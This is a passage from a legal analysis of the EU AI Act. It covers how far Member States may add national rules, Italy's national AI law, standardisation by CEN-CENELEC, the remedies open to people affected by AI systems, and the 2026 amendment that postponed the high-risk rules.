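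The Act would probably prevent a Member State from making a carbon limit a condition of sale for AI systems. The state could argue that the Act regulates risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not carbon emissions. But Article 1 also names environmental protection among the Act's purposes, and the Act addresses energy use through technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct, which suggests that Parliament and Council considered the subject and chose not to set a limit. A cap on data centres' energy consumption would be easier to defend, because it would regulate the building regardless of the software running there.

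France should be able to keep most of its transparency rules for public-sector algorithms. Under a 2016 law and a 2017 decree, an authority that uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone must tell them so. On request, it must also explain what data the algorithm used and how it weighted them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared that France might have to stop applying these rules to systems that were not high-risk. Article 50(6) now largely removes that risk, because the duties fall on the authority as deployer. Many of these algorithms, such as a formula that calculates a benefit, may also fall outside the Act's narrower definition of AI. France would have a weaker case if it made disclosure a condition for selling the software.

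A total ban on live facial recognition by police is the clearest example of a rule Member States can still adopt. The Act prohibits the practice unless a Member State passes a law to authorise it within strict limits, so a government that wants a ban can decline to legislate. Article 5(5) also permits an explicit ban, but it covers only the use of the cameras and software, so it does not permit a ban on selling them.

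### Asking the Commission for permission

Under Article 114(4) to (10) TFEU, a Member State can ask to depart from a harmonised rule that conflicts with its national rule. The conditions depend on whether the national rule is older or newer than the EU law.

Under paragraph 4, a state may ask to keep an existing rule, but it must justify the rule on grounds of the environment, the working environment, or one of the "major needs" in Article 36, which include public policy, public security and human health. Fundamental rights are not among these grounds, although France could try to present its 2016 law as a matter of public policy.

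Paragraph 5, on new rules, is much stricter. The state must base the rule on new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and must show a problem specific to its own territory that arose after the EU law was adopted. A state therefore cannot use paragraph 5 for a new rule against discriminatory software unless the rule concerns the workplace. A carbon limit would concern the environment, but the harm from carbon emissions is global, so a state would struggle to show a problem specific to its territory. When Upper Austria tried to ban genetically modified crops, the Commission refused because it found neither new evidence nor a specific local problem, and the Court upheld the refusal in 2007.

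The remaining paragraphs set out the procedure:

1. The state notifies the rule and its reasons to the Commission.
2. The Commission has six months to approve or reject it, after checking for arbitrary discrimination, disguised trade restrictions and obstacles to the internal market. It can take up to six more months in complex cases that pose no danger to human health. If it does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved (paragraph 6).
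3. If it approves the rule, it must immediately consider whether to propose changing the EU law for everyone (paragraph 7). It must also consider proposing EU measures when a state reports a specific public-health problem in a harmonised field (paragraph 8).
4. The Commission or another Member State can take a government that misuses these powers straight to the Court of Justice (paragraph 9).

Under Article 114(10), harmonising laws should also, where appropriate, let states take provisional protective measures subject to EU supervision. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities this power over individual systems, including high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. Gill-Pedro expects the Court to treat orders against CE-marked systems as exceptions to free movement and to require the authority to prove that they are necessary. Because the power covers only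 individual systems, it does not allow a national parliament to make general rules.

### Italy's AI law

Italy has tested these limits. Its government drafted a national AI law in the spring of 2024, before the Council had adopted the Act. On 2 August 2024 it notified the bill to the Commission under a 2015 directive that requires governments to submit draft technical rules and wait at least three months before adopting them. National courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that the government failed to notify.

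The Commission replied on 4 November 2024 with a detailed opinion, a formal warning that a draft may obstruct the internal market. According to Burelli's *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”* (2025), the opinion formally concerned two provisions. One directed public bodies to favour AI suppliers that kept critical data in Italian data centres. The other required a visible "IA" mark at the start and end of broadcasts containing AI-generated material, and required video platforms to let users flag such content.

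The labelling rule was stricter than the Act, which requires synthetic content to be detectable and deepfakes to be disclosed but does not prescribe those letters. Even an identical rule would have been open to objection. Since 1973 the Court has held that Member States may not re-enact an EU regulation in a way that hides its EU origin, because a regulation applies directly.

According to Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, a law firm's account of the opinion, the Commission also asked Italy to drop restrictions on the use of AI in professions such as law when the system was not high-risk. It wanted Italy to limit what doctors had to tell patients to the fact that they were using AI. The Commission thus treated the absence of EU duties as a reason for Member States not to create any, which is close to what Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had predicted. The Commission's interpretation does not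 bind the Court, and Burelli doubts that the Act is a maximum harmonisation measure in the strict sense, given how much it leaves to Member States. But Burelli also argues that the Act covers every sector it does not expressly exclude, so Italy could not defend its rules simply by calling them health or justice policy.

Agrati (2025) recounts in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* that the Italian Senate gave way on most points. The Senate deleted the labelling article, adopted the Act's definitions and reduced the duty to patients. It replaced a list of permitted uses of AI in the courts with a rule that judges must decide questions of law and evidence themselves. It also weakened the preference for Italian data centres, which public bodies "may" favour for strategic data. Agrati still considers that clause discriminatory, and wrote in July 2025 that the Commission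 might yet bring infringement proceedings.

The resulting Italian law, Law 132/2025, entered into force on 10 October 2025. Article 1(2) requires courts and officials to interpret the law in line with the AI Act, and Article 3(5) provides that it creates no obligations beyond those in the Act (Italian Parliament, 2025). *Italy's AI Law*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes these limits to the Commission's scrutiny.

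Yet some of the law's provisions plainly do add requirements. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) notes that children under 14 need parental consent to access AI systems of any risk level. EU data-protection law lets Member States set an age for consent to online services, which covers part of this rule but perhaps not all. A provider could object either that Article 3(5) leaves the rule without effect or that the AI Act overrides it.

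The law creates a crime of spreading deceptive deepfakes that cause unjust harm, punishable by one to five years in prison. This crime is much less likely to conflict with the Act because it punishes what a person does with the content and sets no condition for selling the software.

The Italian government gave preliminary approval to implementing decrees on 10 June 2026, according to Jones Day's *Italy's AI Compliance Push Enters A New Phase* (2026). A month later the EU amended the AI Act. Under Recital 4 of the amendment (Parliament and Council text of 18 June 2026), authorities should prevent overlaps and inconsistent interpretations when they enforce sectoral and national laws. This assumes that national laws will continue to exist alongside the Act, although the recital does not settle which ones may.

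### The power to sign treaties on AI

Harmonisation can also take away Member States' power to make international agreements. Under Article 3(2) TFEU, only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU signed it, and the Commission took the view that the AI Act had given the EU exclusive power to do so.

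The Act does not expressly give the EU exclusive power over the convention. The Commission's argument depends on how far the convention and the Act overlap. They overlap considerably, since both regulate AI systems throughout their life cycle according to risk. But in a 1993 opinion on an International Labour Organization convention, the Court held that the EU's power is not exclusive where both EU and international rules set only minimum standards, because a state can then comply with whichever is stricter without undermining the other.

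The AI convention lets its parties give wider protection than it requires, and much of it concerns how public authorities use AI. If the Act sets only minimum duties for deployers, as the Council's lawyers and Gill-Pedro maintain, the Commission's argument for exclusive EU power is weaker for that part of the convention. The argument is stronger for rules on how companies design and sell AI systems, where the Act leaves Member States little to negotiate about.

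## Whether product-safety law can protect fundamental rights

If Member States can add little to the Act's rules on how companies design and sell AI systems, people's rights at that stage depend on the Act's own requirements, which follow a model built for products such as toys and lifts. When an unsafe toy injures someone, the injury is usually visible, but most applicants rejected by a discriminatory CV filter never learn that it discriminated against them.

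### The case for acting before harm occurs

The best argument for the product-safety approach is that it can prevent discrimination. Equality law applies mainly after discrimination has happened, and relies on a victim who suspects it and can afford to pursue a claim. Under the AI Act, whether or not anyone suspects discrimination, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its training data for bias, document how accurately it works for particular groups, and design it so that a person can override it, all before selling it. If a provider corrects hiring software at this stage, the correction protects applicants to every employer that buys it.

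A provider often needs to know the ethnicity or disabilities of the people in its data to check for bias, and EU data-protection law restricts the use of such information. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the 2021 draft relaxed the restriction only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems and models, though testing for bias remains optional for those it newly covers. They may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary and where synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate, and they must delete it afterwards.

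The Act also preserves existing rights and remedies under EU law, including data protection, employment and equality law (recital 9), so it does not have to supply every remedy itself.

Courts must also interpret the Act in line with the Charter. In *Ligue des droits humains* (Case C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice upheld a directive on airline passenger data only by reading it narrowly to comply with the Charter. The directive let authorities screen passengers against "pre-determined" criteria, which the Court held ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. A court could read the AI Act's vague duty to take "appropriate" measures against bias just as strictly. But courts cannot use interpretation to add a duty or a remedy that the legislature left out.

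### Who writes the detailed rules

Many of the Act's requirements are vague. For example, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and the remaining risks must be "acceptable". The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to turn such phrases into standards that companies can apply. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the two bodies "arcane electrical standardisation bodies with no fundamental rights experience".

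Standards are voluntary, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected most providers to follow them because this is cheaper and legally safer. They concluded that the standards bodies would do the real rule-making. Consumer groups struggle to afford to take part in that process, many affected communities have no EU-level organisation to represent them, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards.

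Critics also saw a constitutional problem with relying on standards bodies to protect fundamental rights. Since its 1958 judgment in *Meroni*, the Court of Justice has limited how far EU institutions may delegate discretionary power to outside bodies. Deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate seems far more political than deciding the size of a test cylinder for toys. The system also rests on the premise that standards are voluntary technical documents, and the Court has partly abandoned that premise. It held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

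The Court has not declared the system unlawful, and two safeguards in the AI Act help to defend it. The Commission reviews the substance of each standard before giving it legal effect, according to its *General FAQ*. It may also write its own "common specifications" if the standards do too little to protect fundamental rights.

Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that notified bodies specific to the AI Act might never be needed, since even providers of biometric systems could switch to self-assessment once standards existed. The final Act keeps the self-assessment option for biometric systems.

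Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, criticise a further concession that the Council introduced and Parliament accepted. A provider may decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the requirements. The provider must document this assessment and register the system, but the 2026 amendment removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the register. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, which should keep most CV-ranking software subject to the requirements.

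*Regulating AI in Europe* (Edwards, 2022), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects to treating AI like a dishwasher, which one manufacturer finishes before it leaves the factory. In its example, an academic's free algorithm passes through a start-up and a cloud company to a government department. The system becomes high-risk only when the department uses it, and by then the department may have no access to the training data.

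The 2026 amendment deals with part of this problem. When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, or risk a fine. But the provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Why a limit on discrimination is harder to standardise than a load limit

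Product safety and fundamental rights also have different standards. Product-safety law accepts some remaining risk if it is low enough across all users, but a right belongs to each person, and whoever restricts it must justify doing so. Almada and Petit's 2025 article in the *Common Market Law Review* placed the Act between "the rock of product safety and the hard place of fundamental rights".

A lift is easier to test against a technical standard than a CV filter is. A standard can require the lift's brake to stop a car carrying 25 per cent more than its rated load. Two competent laboratories testing the brake will get the same result, and that result doesn't depend on who is in the lift.

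Suppose a CV filter learns from 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom managers rated 50 men and 30 women as suitable. A filter that reproduces these ratings exactly shortlists 50 men and 30 women. A filter that gives both sexes the same chance by shortlisting 40 of each must reject at least ten men the managers thought suitable and accept at least ten women they did not. Which filter is fairer depends largely on whether the managers were biased, and the data may not show that.

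EU equality law sets no numerical threshold for indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In *Seymour-Smith* (Case C-167/97, 1999), 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court thought this gap did not appear considerable, but added that a smaller gap could also be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for years. Whether a criterion is justified also depends on the job. A test of physical strength may be lawful for firefighters and unlawful for accountants, so a standards committee cannot decide in advance whether such a test is lawful for every employer.

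A standard could still require providers to report shortlisting and error rates by sex, age and ethnic origin, and to explain which measure of fairness they chose. Courts would then have better evidence and would still decide what is lawful. The standard would do harm if employers and judges took the CE mark as proof that the software does not discriminate.

AI in regulated products counts as high-risk only on grounds of physical safety. Under the 2026 amendment, AI used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. So a lift's voice control that fails to understand passengers with a speech impairment may well exclude them without being high-risk.

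### What the final Act offers affected people

The 2021 draft gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that complaints had driven much of the case law on data protection, where regulators were reluctant to confront powerful companies. Market surveillance authorities would have to assess manipulative design and the digital welfare state as well as products, yet the Commission expected each Member State to need only 1 to 25 extra staff for the work. Edwards thought that giving affected people no rights was incompatible with the law's aim of protecting fundamental rights.

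The Parliament and the Council responded by adding Articles 27, 85 and 86. The Commission's draft already let bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents and request technical tests, and these powers are now in Article 77.

| Article | What it gives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess effects on fundamental rights before first use | Most private employers are exempt, and nobody has to approve the assessment or consult affected people |
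| 77 | Equality bodies, data-protection authorities and similar bodies can obtain documents about AI systems and request a technical test | No power under the Act to order changes or a withdrawal |
| 85 | Any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority | No right to a decision, an appeal or compensation |
| 86 | People can ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them and relies on an Annex III system | No right to a new decision or to data on how the system treats other people |

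The duty in Article 27 to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment covers only some deployers. A public hospital must assess its recruitment software but a supermarket chain need not, although rejected applicants need the same protection in both cases. The Act's own list of fines omits breaches of this duty, so penalties depend on national law. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment that data-protection law already requires. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but a privacy assessment may not examine discrimination.

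The amendment to Article 77 lets rights bodies ask for information as well as documents, but requires them to go through the market surveillance authority, which must respond "without undue delay". Equality bodies therefore depend on an authority that may have other priorities, though they can still question a company directly if other laws give them that power.

Article 85 only partly meets the 2021 objection. An authority must take a complaint into account when it plans its work, but need not act on it. A data-protection authority must tell complainants the outcome, and complainants can go to court if it ignores them for three months. Article 85 is also weaker than the EU's former timber regulation, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had suggested borrowing from. Under that regulation, authorities should endeavour to carry out checks when someone raised a substantiated concern.

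### One CV-screening tool and one rejected applicant

Suppose a software company trains a CV-ranking tool on ten years of hiring decisions for launch in 2028, after the high-risk rules have taken effect. It finds that the tool marks down applicants for career breaks, which are more common among women. The Act requires the company to take appropriate measures against this bias. The company gives career breaks less weight, records the remaining gap in its technical file, assesses its own compliance and applies the CE mark. An employer that built the tool for its own use would have the same duties.

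A retail chain buys the tool. As a private employer, it does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, though data-protection law will probably require it to assess the effects on privacy. It must assign competent staff to oversee the tool, keep the tool's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system.

A 52-year-old woman returning from a long career break applies and receives a rejection within an hour. She has several options, and they do different things:

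- **An explanation.** Under Article 86, the chain must tell her what role the tool played and the main elements of the decision. She may learn that her score was low because of a gap in employment. She will not learn how other women scored.
- **Data-protection law.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that are solely automated. In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a credit score already counts as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If the chain's recruiters follow the ranking almost automatically, she can argue the same. Where an exception in the GDPR allows the practice, she can usually still demand that a person review the decision. She can also seek compensation for unlawful processing.
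- **A complaint under the AI Act.** The market surveillance authority can order the provider to correct the tool or withdraw it, and can impose a fine. This may help later applicants, but she receives nothing.
- **Equality law.** She can sue the chain for indirect discrimination on grounds of sex or age. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the chain must prove that there was none.

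Those facts are difficult to establish. In *Meister* (Case C-415/10, 2012), a company twice rejected a software developer without an interview, and she asked to see the file of the person it hired. The Court held that she had no right to the information, but that refusing to disclose anything could count against the employer.

The AI Act could make the most difference here. An equality body can use Article 77 to obtain the technical file, which records the gap between men and women, and can request a test of the system if the file is not enough. The applicant cannot do this herself, so the benefit to her depends largely on whether the equality body has the staff and interest to take up her case.

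She is also unlikely to succeed if she sues the software company. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not discrimination alone.

This applicant therefore gets her remedy from equality law and evidence from the AI Act. That supports the defenders' claim that the Act works alongside existing law. But she cannot enforce most of the provider's duties herself, which supports the critics.

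### Late standards

Her case assumes that the provider had an accepted way of measuring bias. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's document register. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by letting AI standards skip the final formal vote if national members backed them in the earlier consultation, called the enquiry. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments made during the enquiry are then left for the next version. CEN and CENELEC may therefore publish a standard with a flaw that a rights group has already pointed out.

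CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the Act in July 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, which is the most conventional of the subjects being standardised. Publication alone does not create a presumption of conformity. According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, the standards on data quality, risk management and human oversight were still in development that month, as was the one on bias, which the CV-ranking company needs most.

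Participation in standard-setting also remains a problem. In slides from a January seminar held by CEN-CENELEC (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation said its right to give an opinion on standards has "limited teeth". The 34 national standards bodies hold the votes, and the confederation does not have enough experts to send one to each.

A complaint that the public cannot see the agendas and minutes of the AI standards committee prompted an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called these issues significant because the standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. The problem is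 still unresolved five years after Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised it.

### The postponement of 2026

Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk rules because the standards were missing and Member States had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

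The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that the final text sets fixed dates instead. This protects the public from an open-ended delay. But if the standard on bias is late again, the rules will still apply, and providers will have to interpret the requirements without it.

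The delay affects Articles 27, 77, 85 and 86 unevenly. Article 27 moves to December 2027 with the high-risk rules. Articles 77 and 85 have applied since August 2026, so people can already complain about, for example, prohibited practices. Article 86 also formally applies, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are not yet in force. A rejected applicant therefore probably cannot use it before December 2027.

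Some applicants may have to wait much longer. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. The amendment makes clear that a company that has sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling the same model. A CV filter launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline.

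The amendment also changes how the Act overlaps with other product laws. AI in machinery, such as a factory robot's safety system, no longer falls under the Act's main regime. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation by August 2028. The list of rules these must reflect includes the Act's rules for providers but not its duties for deployers. For other products, such as lifts and medical devices, the Commission may grant exemptions from individual requirements of the Act where the product's own law protects people at least as well. It must not lower the overall level of protection, but levels will be hard to compare for rights that older product laws barely mention.

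Parliament and Council maintained that the amendment was not meant to reduce protection. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups, called it a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". EDRi is right about people applying for jobs in 2026 and 2027, who lose sixteen months of protection they would have had under the original Act.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint, that the high-risk regime is excessive. She considers the amendment mostly cosmetic because it moved the deadlines without changing the design. The standards have to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that works in one sector may be close to meaningless in another. Few notified bodies are competent under several product laws. She argues that rules this complex do not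 protect fundamental rights better, and that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time.

Raposo gives no figures for the burden and does not show which duties the EU could drop without exposing people to harm. But her point about general standards applies well to the CV filter, since a criterion that is lawful for one job may be unlawful for another. Standards written for particular uses, such as recruitment, would partly address both her complaint and the critics'. They would also take more time and more experts to write, and CEN and CENELEC are already short of time.
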